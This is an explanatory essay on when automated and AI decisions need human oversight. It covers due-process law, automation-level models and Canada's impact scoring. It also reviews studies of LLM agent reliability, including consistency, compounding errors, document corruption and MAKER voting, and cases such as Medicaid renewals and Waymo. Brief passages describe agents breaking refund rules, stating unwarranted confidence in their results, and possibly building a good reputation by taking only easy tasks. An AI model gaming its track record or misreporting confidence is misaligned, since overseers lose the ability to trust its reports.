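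Under American due-process law, the right to be heard before a decision has for decades depended partly on how much harm an error would do. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to consider how important the person's interest is, how likely the existing procedure is to produce an error, how much extra safeguards would help and what they would cost the government. It then allowed the government to stop disability benefits without a prior hearing, partly because recipients were not necessarily as poor as those in *Goldberg*, and partly because the decisions relied mostly on medical reports, which an official can assess on paper.

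Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave engineers a comparable method in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divide a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The scale for choosing an action has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, at level 6 it does so unless a person vetoes it within a limited time, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores people.

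To choose a level of automation, the designer first asks how it would affect people's workload, their awareness of what is happening, their tendency to trust the machine too much and their skills. If those effects look acceptable, the designer asks how reliable the automation is and how harmful wrong outcomes would be, and lowers the level if necessary. Parasuraman and colleagues treat risk as the cost of an error multiplied by its probability. A 0.1% chance of sending someone a duplicate letter hardly matters, but the same chance of wrongly cutting off $20,000 a year is an expected loss of $20 a year per case.

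The method separates decisions that look equally routine. When the agency reviews a file, it can renew the payment or stop it, using the same form and rules, and both outcomes may be common. A wrong renewal costs public money and may leave the recipient with a debt, but a wrong stop can leave the recipient unable to pay rent within weeks. The agency could reasonably let the system renew payments on its own and require a person to approve every stop, much as VA lets software grant death benefits and sends the remaining claims to staff.

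This method includes Bainbridge's concern, because designers must consider loss of skill as one of the effects on people. But the model sets no numerical threshold, so two careful designers could still choose different levels of automation for the same task.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government has turned this kind of judgement into a score. Before a department starts using software to make, or help make, decisions that affect people's legal rights, privileges or interests, it must complete a questionnaire and publish the results. The questionnaire, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 75. A department that earns at least 60 of those 75 points (80%) may deduct 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum,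 determines which of four impact levels the system is assigned.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system alone |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | The system alone |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A person |

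The last two columns follow the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government has since amended the Directive, but how much human involvement it requires still depends on the level.

These descriptions depend heavily on reversibility and duration, which capture something that the size of a payment does not. A department can repay a missing $950 but can't return a flat that the landlord has let to someone else. Reversibility and duration are also easier to judge in advance than the total harm. But the department still has to decide whether it is describing the effect on the agency's accounts or on the recipient's life, because a stopped payment that is easy to reverse in the accounts may have effects on the recipient that are not.

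The arithmetic has some odd results. Suppose a system scores 95 of the 169 risk points, or 56%. That puts it at level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the department earns 60 points for its safeguards, the score falls to about 81, or 48%, and the system may decide alone, even though a wrong decision would harm the recipient as much as before. This is defensible if the safeguards make wrong decisions rarer or easier to correct, but the department can also earn points for consultations and privacy measures, which may do neither.

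The questions about impact, including those on reversibility and duration, supply at most 52 points, and the data section supplies up to 55. A system with the maximum score for impact and for the type of decision, and no points elsewhere, would get 60 points, or 36%, and could run without a person. This is an extreme case, since real systems with grave effects will almost certainly score points in other sections, but it shows that severe consequences aren't enough on their own to require a human decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the answer, so a department that knows little about its system may get a lower level than one that has investigated it.

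The Directive's scope also depends partly on routineness. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes "repetitive tasks of a clerical nature", such as checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, and software that applies straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age, without replacing judgement. Nobody has to score these systems, although a faulty check for missing fields can do harm, as it can under the EU's exemption for narrow tasks. The agency's renewals could be partly exempt for the same reason, at least where eligibility depends only on age and address.

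In *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrule the system, and use these records to correct problems. Such records would help because an assessment made in advance can only predict consequences. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) also matches oversight to risk. It advises more formal and fail-safe oversight where automated processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter approaches elsewhere.

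### Properties of a task that an agent could do

A proposal from Google DeepMind extends this way of thinking to AI agents that pass work to one another. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, list eleven characteristics of a task that should affect who does it and under what supervision. How often the task recurs is not among them. Two of the characteristics, uncertainty and subjectivity, are usually low in routine tasks. Three others matter more for supervision:

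- Criticality is how important the task is and how bad a failure would be.
- Verifiability is how difficult and expensive it is to check the result. Software can test computer code automatically, while open-ended research needs either an agent that deserves a lot of trust or laborious checking.
- Reversibility is how far anyone can undo the effects. Drafting an email is reversible and sending it is not, although an office does both all day.

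Tomašev and colleagues use these properties to decide when to delegate a task and how to respond if it fails. They would hand over a task only if someone can verify its outcome precisely. If the result is too subjective, expensive or complex to check, the delegator should split the task into smaller parts until each one can be checked. If a reversible task goes wrong, the system may assign it to another agent, but if an irreversible and critical task fails, the system must stop or call a person.

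Tomašev and colleagues do relax the rules for simple work. Tasks with low criticality, high certainty and short duration may skip the whole procedure, because arranging and checking them could take more effort than the tasks justify. For "routine low-stakes tasks", agents can hold standing permissions instead of seeking approval each time. But these tasks are defined by low criticality and high reversibility, so the word "routine" adds little. A payroll agent that sends irreversible transfers every month would not qualify, even though its work is routine.

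They also warn that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. An organisation can mislead itself in a similar way if it gives an agent easy files for a year and then treats the clean record as evidence that the agent can handle difficult ones.

The framework is a design, not an experiment, so it provides no evidence that agents supervised this way do less harm. It also leaves the hardest estimates to the delegator. A late payment may be a nuisance to a recipient with savings but lead to eviction for one without, and the file may not show whether the recipient has savings. Routineness is at least easy to observe. Criticality is a better basis for deciding how much supervision a task needs, but an organisation may judge it less accurately, particularly if the people who estimate the harm also want to save money.

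### Where the views part

Several of these disagreements depend on facts that people can investigate:

- If AI systems rarely fail on simple, repeated tasks, routineness is useful evidence about reliability, even though it leaves out the cost of failure.
- If most of the harm falls on a few unusual cases, good results on ordinary files say little about safety, and a person who can hear exceptions becomes more valuable.
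- The more often rules, forms and applicants change, the less a past test can justify leaving a system alone.
- A small error rate may be tolerable in a hundred cases and intolerable in a million, especially if one defect causes all the errors.
- Keeping people on the work prevents harm only if reviewers and appeals catch a good share of the mistakes.
- If people lose their skills quickly once they stop doing a task, automating it also makes it harder to supervise the system or to take the work back.

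## Do AI systems fail less on simple, repeated tasks?

This question is mainly about language-model agents, which may treat identical cases differently, unlike fixed-rule systems. If agents were rarely inconsistent on simple work, routineness would be useful evidence of reliability. Researchers have studied this by giving agents the same task several times and by giving them long jobs made up of easy steps.

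### The same task, five times

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). In τ-bench's airline customer service tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings in a database, and issues refunds or changes flights according to written policies. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. They also used 165 questions from GAIA, which an agent answers by searching the web, reading files or running code. GAIA's designers chose questions that people find conceptually simple, and people typically get more than 90% right.

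Each agent attempted every task five times, with random variation turned down as far as the models allowed. Rabanser and colleagues then scored four aspects of reliability separately from accuracy:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result on each attempt, takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of computing.
- Robustness is how well accuracy holds up when a tool fails, data arrive in a different format or the user words the request differently.
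- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it is more confident on the tasks that it gets right.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule, for instance by changing a booking without permission, and how serious the breaches are.

The measure closest to the question here is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, the task scores

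(2p − 1)²,

and the agent's overall score is the average over all tasks. A task that the agent solves in four of five attempts scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes out of five score 0.04, and five out of five score 1. No successes at all also score 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. This makes sense for planning, since an organisation can keep an agent away from tasks that it always gets wrong, but can't do so if the failures are random.

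Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved on other attempts. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between attempts.

Five attempts are too few to measure high reliability precisely. An agent that fails a task one time in 20 would still succeed in all five attempts 77% of the time (0.95^5). The agency in the running example would need to know whether its error rate on ordinary files was 0.1% or 1%, and a test of this size can't distinguish the two.

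### Structured work and open-ended work

Accuracy rose steadily across the models in the study, which came out over about two years. Overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks but barely on GAIA. Agents were also generally more consistent on the customer-service tasks.

This partly supports the view that routineness is a good enough guide. An airline agent follows written policies and chooses from a short list of actions, so it has fewer ways to go wrong than an agent searching the web. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this explanation, but note that the benchmarks' difficulty or how they tested the agents may also have contributed. Two benchmarks are too few to separate these causes.

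The effect of rewording a request fits the same explanation. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model rewrite each task as a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations and minor typos but the same meaning. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the customer-service tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. An airline agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few valid actions, while an agent on the open web may start a different search and build on the misunderstanding. An office that takes applications on a fixed form may therefore get steadier results than one that takes them by email.

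AI systems are more accurate on simple tasks in GAIA, which has three levels of difficulty, from questions that need one or two steps to questions that need six or more. Every model was less accurate on the harder questions. But outcome consistency rose with difficulty for some models and fell for others, partly because a model that nearly always fails is consistent. Robustness to tool failures and changed formats had no systematic relation to difficulty, so an agent that handles a broken connection badly on a hard task will probably also handle it badly on an easy one.

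The customer-service results are less reassuring on safety. Rabanser and colleagues had an AI model check the record of each conversation for rule breaches, including failing to check a customer's identity or granting an unauthorised exception. For every model tested, the most common breach was getting an amount of money wrong, such as refunding more than the customer had paid. The newest models broke the rules least, and serious breaches were rare. But calculating a refund is among the most routine parts of the job, and a fixed-rule program would do it exactly. An airline could reduce this risk by having ordinary software calculate the amount while the agent handles the conversation.

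Structured work also did not make it easier to tell which results to check. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. All the agents were overconfident on the customer-service tasks, although newer Claude models were somewhat less so. For most models, checking the low-confidence answers was no better at finding failures than checking answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models had at least some ability to recognise their failures. The customer-service estimates are rough because they are based on 26 tasks, but if they hold, an organisation that plans to check only doubtful cases would need some other way to find them.

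The study has further limits. Rabanser and colleagues ran each benchmark with a single agent program, and a different one might have produced different results. They also turned down random variation, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. The newest models tested, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, date from April and May 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. Those probably fail less often, but their consistency needs to be tested separately, since accuracy improved much faster than reliability in this study.

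### Small errors in a long job

An agent seldom finishes a task in one step. To renew a payment it might open the file, read a certificate, compare two dates, look up a rule, calculate an amount and write a letter. If each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and nobody corrects mistakes, then a job of n steps succeeds with probability

p^n.

If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, a 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time and a 1,000-step job about 37%. Even if a renewal took only ten steps, an agent with the same per-step success rate would get about 1% of the agency's renewals wrong, ten times the running example system's error rate on ordinary files.

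*From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) gives a starker example, in which a system that gets each step right 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of finishing 20 steps correctly. Alenezi regards p^n as an upper bound because real errors are often correlated and can cascade. The formula does overstate the chance of success if each step becomes more error-prone as the job goes on. But if mistakes cluster in a few bad runs, more of the other runs finish without any, and the formula understates it.

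Test results fit the general pattern. Wang and colleagues compared agents' results across 43 benchmarks and found that success drops sharply as tasks need more steps, even in software engineering, where agents do best. However, the benchmarks are a poor sample of routine work because they concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment, and include few or no long tasks from most other fields.

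The formula also has an encouraging side, which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, emphasise. Solving it for the number of steps gives the longest job that a model can finish with a chosen probability s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, while a model with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance at about 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point therefore lets a model handle tasks ten times as long, but it would hardly change the model's score on a benchmark of short tasks.

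### Trivial steps, many times over

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave each model a table that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and gave the new total without writing out any reasoning. The task was highly routine, since the model didn't have to plan anything or know anything it hadn't been given.

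All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with constant accuracy would do that badly only if it were right on at most about 95.5% of turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task needed no extra knowledge.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the job went on, partly because the conversation grew longer, which is a known problem for language models. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, some correct and some wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers a model had in its history, the more likely it was to make a new mistake, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a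 text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a series of errors may be another error. Very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 if their history was correct, but they also got worse when it contained mistakes.

People usually get better at a task as they repeat it, but Sinha and colleagues conclude that language models, unlike traditional machines, are "more susceptible to failure when used for executing repetitive tasks". Their evidence supports this only for repetition within one conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers. An agency that starts a new session for each file would avoid the problem, and Sinha and colleagues found that removing the earlier history helped.

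In the same study, earlier mistakes did not make models trained to reason in writing before they answer ("thinking" models) less accurate. The Qwen3 versions with this ability were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Another test measured how many numbers models could add up in a single turn while staying at least 80% accurate. Without written reasoning, even very large models could add no more than about six. With it, GPT-5 added 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 added 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120. These were the leading models of September 2025, so current ones can probably add more.

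The task is artificial, since a spreadsheet could do the addition, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long jobs in practice. A real agent would have more actions to choose from and might correct an earlier mistake, which their main measure counts as a failure even if it is later corrected. But the experiment does show that a model can be nearly perfect at a single step and still be unreliable over a thousand of them, although people tend to assume that the first kind of accuracy brings the second.

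### Editing one document repeatedly

Office work involves documents more often than sums. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, computer code and music notation. To measure damage without having people check every result, the study used pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. For example, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would recover the original. A program written for each field compares the content of the two versions, so changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot.

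Each model made ten such round trips, or 20 edits, on the same document. Each edit took place in a new session, so the model didn't see its earlier conversations, but any damage stayed in the document. After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The average for all 19 models was about 50%. Laban and colleagues called a model ready for a field if it kept at least 98% of the content. Most models met this standard for the programming language Python and for no other field, and the best model met it in 11 of the 52 fields.

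About 80% of the damage came from round trips in which a document lost at least ten percentage points at once, and the round trips between them went almost perfectly. Better models had fewer of these failures and had them later, but 38% of the best model's runs still contained at least one. A person who inspected a few early edits could easily find nothing wrong. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly left it in place but changed it, which is harder to notice.

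Short tests predicted later performance poorly. After two edits, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had both preserved about 91% of the content. After 20, GPT-5 had preserved 48% and Kimi K2.5 64%.

Laban and colleagues also compared varied edits with repeated ones. In one version of the test, the model made between five and ten different kinds of edit. In the other, it repeated a single kind of edit and its reversal ten times. GPT-5.4 preserved about 67% of the content with varied edits and 87% with the repeated one. Three other models had similar gaps.

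This is the clearest evidence for treating repetition as a sign of reliability, but the advantage appeared only when a model applied the same edit again to a document it had already changed. After the first round trip, before the models had repeated anything, the two versions gave nearly the same results. Laban and colleagues think the model settles into a stable cycle as it repeats the edit. When the agency renews its next payment, the agent gets a new file, so each renewal is more like a first round trip, in which GPT-5.4 lost about 6% of the content whether or not it would later repeat the edit.

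The kind of document mattered too. Laban and colleagues analysed single round trips in detail for GPT-5.2, which did better on documents that repeat the same phrases and patterns. It preserved about 97% of the content in science and engineering files, but 92% in structured records and 90% in everyday documents. Longer documents also fared much worse. Over 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 60% of documents of 10,000. Two offices doing the same repetitive work could therefore get quite different results if one keeps longer files.

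These figures probably overstate the danger for simple clerical work. Laban and colleagues left out edits that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet, and chose edits that require restructuring much of the document. Nobody reviewed the edits or asked for corrections. Giving four of the models basic tools for running code and editing files made the results slightly worse, but Laban and colleagues say more sophisticated agent software might do better. Models have also improved quickly. GPT-4o preserved 15% of the content, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 72%.

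### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best counterexample to this pessimism about long jobs. It describes MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks without making a mistake. In the puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, so a model that got 99.9% of moves right would make about a thousand mistakes.

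MAKER calls a language model separately for each move. The model receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. It doesn't receive the earlier history, so it can't repeat bad patterns from it. MAKER also discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, since the model's reasoning has often gone wrong in these cases. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

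The remaining errors are the job of a vote. MAKER asks the model for the same move several times and stops when one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, which is the worst case. With k = 3, the right answer might win by five votes to two. Any particular sequence of such votes has probability p^5 × (1 − p)^2. Its mirror image, in which the wrong answer wins five to two, has probability p^2 × (1 − p)^5. The right answer is therefore favoured by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^3, and this factor is the same for every pair of mirror images. For any lead k, the chance that the right answer wins is

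1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of finishing the whole puzzle. The table shows the result for a model that is right 99% of the time.

| Lead needed (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Expected wrong steps | Chance of no errors in the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 10,500 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | about 107 | practically zero |
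| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | about 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | about 0.01 | 99% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes an error about 99 times rarer but adds only about one call to the model per step. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer jobs would need few extra calls per step. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that was right more than 99% of the time, so a lead of three votes (k = 3) was enough.

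Majority voting works much better on single steps than on whole jobs. When Sinha and colleagues applied it to their models' final answers on the adding task, it made only a marginal difference. If a model rarely finishes a long job without a mistake, few of its attempts will reach the right answer, so the right answer may not get a majority.

MAKER therefore shows that an unreliable model can be part of a very reliable process, but this reliability depends on conditions that the puzzle satisfies unusually well. Someone has to divide the work into small steps beforehand and supply a correct strategy. Each step needs one right answer that software can compare exactly across votes, and the model must be more likely to give that answer than any single wrong one. If a model is right only 40% of the time on some step and otherwise always makes the same mistake, voting lowers the chance of choosing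 the right answer to 23% with k = 3 and 16% with k = 4.

The errors must also be largely independent. In an early check of 10,000 random steps, the model never got the same step wrong in two separate runs. In the full puzzle, however, more steps had two wrong votes at the start than independent errors would produce, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced this problem, and Meyerson and colleagues think discarding them may be critical to the method. Rabanser and colleagues point out that models often share training data and fail in similar ways, so using several different models would help only to a degree.

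In a benefits office, errors made when facts enter the process would often not be independent. Voting could catch an occasional slip in copying a date or adding up someone's income. It would not help if a certificate was scanned so poorly that the model misread it every time, and the same fault could recur in many other files. It also would not reveal an unrecorded divorce, because every vote would rely on the same incomplete file.

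The steps best suited to voting are often those with the least need for a language model. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, and they chose the puzzle to test performance on long jobs. Where a rule fixes the answer and the facts are already in a database, the agency could use a fixed-rule program to calculate the result. It would then need the agent mainly to read letters and certificates, where people can't always divide the work into clean steps and several votes may share the same mistake.

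## Do the rare cases carry most of the harm?

In the running example, the system makes 980 errors a year on ordinary renewals and 4,000 on unusual ones (20% of 20,000). That is 4,980 errors in a million decisions. The agency could truthfully report 99.5% accuracy even though about 80% of the errors fall on the 2% of recipients with unusual files. Those recipients are 200 times as likely to get a wrong decision as recipients with ordinary files.

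This result depends on the assumed 20% error rate. A group that makes up 2% of the cases accounts for most of the errors only if its error rate is more than 49 times that of the rest (98 divided by 2), which here means above 4.9%. A kind of file that comes up once in 10,000 reaches this agency 100 times a year, so it can account for at most 100 of the 4,980 errors. So very rare cases can cause most of the errors only if there are many different kinds of them.

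The share of harm also depends on how much damage each error does. If a wrong decision on an ordinary file did more than about four times as much damage as one on an unusual file (4,000 divided by 980), ordinary files would account for most of the harm.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose an auditor checks n renewals drawn at random and finds no errors. If the system's true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The auditor can set an upper limit on p by finding the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

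(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 renewals without an error, the 95% limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

That limit applies only to the average over all files. A random sample of 3,000 renewals contains about 60 unusual ones. If the system decided all 60 correctly, the rule would give an upper limit of 3/60, or 5%, for unusual files, which still allows up to 1,000 wrong decisions a year. To support "below 0.1%" for unusual files, the auditor would need 3,000 of them, which would require a random sample of about 150,000 renewals. Sampling the unusual files separately takes much less work, but the agency has to know which files are unusual.

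An audit sample may miss rarer kinds of case entirely. If a kind occurs once in 10,000 files, a sample of 3,000 has about a 74% chance of containing none (0.9999^3,000). The auditor would need about 30,000 files for a 95% chance of seeing even one, and a single error might look like an isolated slip.

A test can also find the errors without showing where they fall. In the running example, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 15 errors, roughly 12 of them among the 60 unusual files. A manager who sees only the overall error rate of 0.5% can't tell that most of the errors are in the unusual files. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how language models handle rare information, notes that industry leaderboards also rarely break results down by group.

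Developers can try to predict failures that a small test would probably miss. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce a particular bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the highest probabilities. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. But someone has to specify the behaviour first, which is difficult if nobody has thought of the unusual case.

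### Groups that nobody has labelled

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied groups of this kind in X-rays. They use the term "hidden stratification" when a label such as "collapsed lung" covers several kinds of case and a good average can hide poor results on one of them.

One model they examined looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87. AUC is the chance that the model gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and 0.77 for patients without one. The model therefore did worse on untreated patients, for whom a collapsed lung can be fatal. Of the collapsed-lung images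 in the test, 80% showed a drain, and the model had probably learned to look partly for the tube.

A radiologist found the problem by reading the model's errors and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain. This method works only if a person can see the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried a simple program that sorts images into clusters. It separated the chest X-rays fairly well, with drains in 17% of images in a high-error cluster and 84% in a low-error one, but it found no meaningful division in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

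Rarity alone did not predict where the models were weak. In the bone and joint X-rays, images with metal hardware were 11% of the abnormal cases, but the model detected them better than average. It did much worse on degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this weakness was unlikely to matter to patients because the disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

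Zhang (2026), in *Not All Irregularity Is Equal*, found a similar pattern in a task with well-known rules, putting Japanese verbs into the past tense. Zhang trained two small models on the task, and both were right about 97% of the time. One irregular type made up 0.9% of the verbs but accounted for 30% of one model's errors and 43% of the other's. Those shares are 34 and 48 times what the type's frequency would predict, so the figure of 40 times in the running example is plausible.

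Other irregular verbs caused far fewer errors. A type with 3% of the verbs caused 25% of the errors in one model and 12% in the other, and a type with a single verb caused none. When Zhang removed only the type that caused the most errors from training and testing, one model's accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99.75%. Removing all the irregular verbs raised it only to 98.95%. This evidence is weak, because the gap between those two results is about three verbs in a test set of roughly 400, and the other model showed almost no gap. The evidence that errors were concentrated in one type is stronger, because the pattern appeared in both models over five training runs.

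### One bad number in a simple sum

Errors can cluster even when every input looks alike. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three small language models on nine school maths problems, each in about 100,000 versions with different names and numbers. They took a majority vote over repeated answers. In one problem about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. In the example they give, it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. A single value accounted for 86% of a second model's failures on one problem, and another value accounted for 81% of the third model's failures on a different problem.

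Few people would pick out 2/7 as an edge case. The failures also became more concentrated as Kim and colleagues added votes, because voting removes only the random errors. These are the most extreme examples, and failures on some other problems were spread more evenly. Kim and colleagues also left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures to measure.

Kim and colleagues use the clustering to test with fewer model runs. With random cases, an auditor would need about 10 million to estimate an error rate of 1 in 100,000 to within roughly 10%. They instead draw more of the inputs that have already caused failures, then give those inputs less weight so that the estimate still describes the normal mix. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer runs. An agency could do something similar with the fields on a form if it knew the right answers, but letters and scanned certificates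 would be harder.

### Medicaid renewals by household

Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, has a renewal process much like the agency's. States must first try to renew each person's coverage using data they already hold, such as wage records, and may ask for a form only if that isn't enough. Children can usually qualify at higher family incomes than adults. Most states set the adult limit at or below 133% of the federal poverty level, while the median limit for children is 255%, counting the related children's programme, CHIP. These figures come from *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), a letter to states from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services.

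In 2023, states were resuming normal coverage renewals after keeping people enrolled because of the pandemic. Some of their systems ran the automatic check by household instead of by person. For a family with an income at 200% of the poverty level, the data might show that the child still qualified but the parent did not. The system then sent the household a form, and if nobody returned it, everyone lost coverage, including the child, whom the state already had enough information to renew.

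CMS told every state to check for this fault. Three weeks later, 30 states had reported it, and nearly 500,000 people were due to get their coverage back, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023). CBS News reported that the 30 included the District of Columbia, and that CMS said "a significant number" of the people were children but could not give a figure.

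The total leaves out Texas because the state was renewing hardly anyone automatically, according to Georgetown CCF's *CMS takes swift action to require states to address Medicaid auto renewal* (2023), an article from a policy centre at Georgetown University. Texas had already ended coverage for at least 500,000 children. That figure doesn't show whether those children still qualified, but a count of people affected by one software fault can miss those who lose coverage for other procedural reasons.

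The families in the Medicaid case were in a common situation, since parents and children often have different eligibility. States could have tested for this because the higher limits for children were part of the written rules. An audit of only the completed automatic renewals might still have found nothing wrong, because the harm fell on people the system had failed to renew.

CMS required states to restore coverage to the date it had ended and to tell people how to get unpaid medical bills covered. This could repair much of the financial damage, but it would not help a child who had gone without treatment in the meantime.

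### A nudity rule with an exception

Software also failed to apply a written exception in a case about breast cancer. In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a picture to raise awareness of the symptoms. Five of its eight photographs showed uncovered nipples. Automated systems at Facebook (now Meta) removed the picture under the nudity rule, although that rule expressly allowed uncovered nipples for breast cancer awareness. The Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its content decisions, therefore overturned the removal in *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*.

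The picture's Portuguese title explained its purpose. The Oversight Board recommended that Facebook improve its detection of images with text on them, so the software had probably detected the nudity but not the words that made it acceptable. A nudity filter could be right about nearly all the pictures it removes and still make this mistake regularly. The harm could also be more serious than usual, because removing this picture could stop someone from recognising a symptom of cancer, while wrongly removing an ordinary holiday photograph mostly annoys the person who posted it.

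The problem came back when Meta removed fifteen more posts under the same policy, including illustrations of symptoms and pictures of mastectomy scars (Meta, *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle*, 2025). These cases show that a platform can know about an exception for years and still fail to apply it, although a few posts that reached a review board can't show how often this happens.

### Driverless cars on streets and freeways

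Driving is a useful comparison because injuries can be counted. Waymo, a driverless-car company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It calculates that its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers.

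Rare situations do not seem to cause most of the recorded harm here. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of about 180, were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, including those where another driver hit the Waymo. If cities had kept Waymo's cars off their streets until the cars could handle every unusual situation, human drivers would presumably have had many of those 841 crashes. A low average error rate can be a good reason to let a system run even if it handles some rare cases badly.

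But Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven too few miles on freeways. It therefore doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways, where they had trouble in 2026. The cars have also driven too few miles overall to tell whether they are involved in fewer fatal crashes.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists 13 cases in April and May in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. Five happened in Phoenix on one day and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on another. The cars had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway driving in late June.

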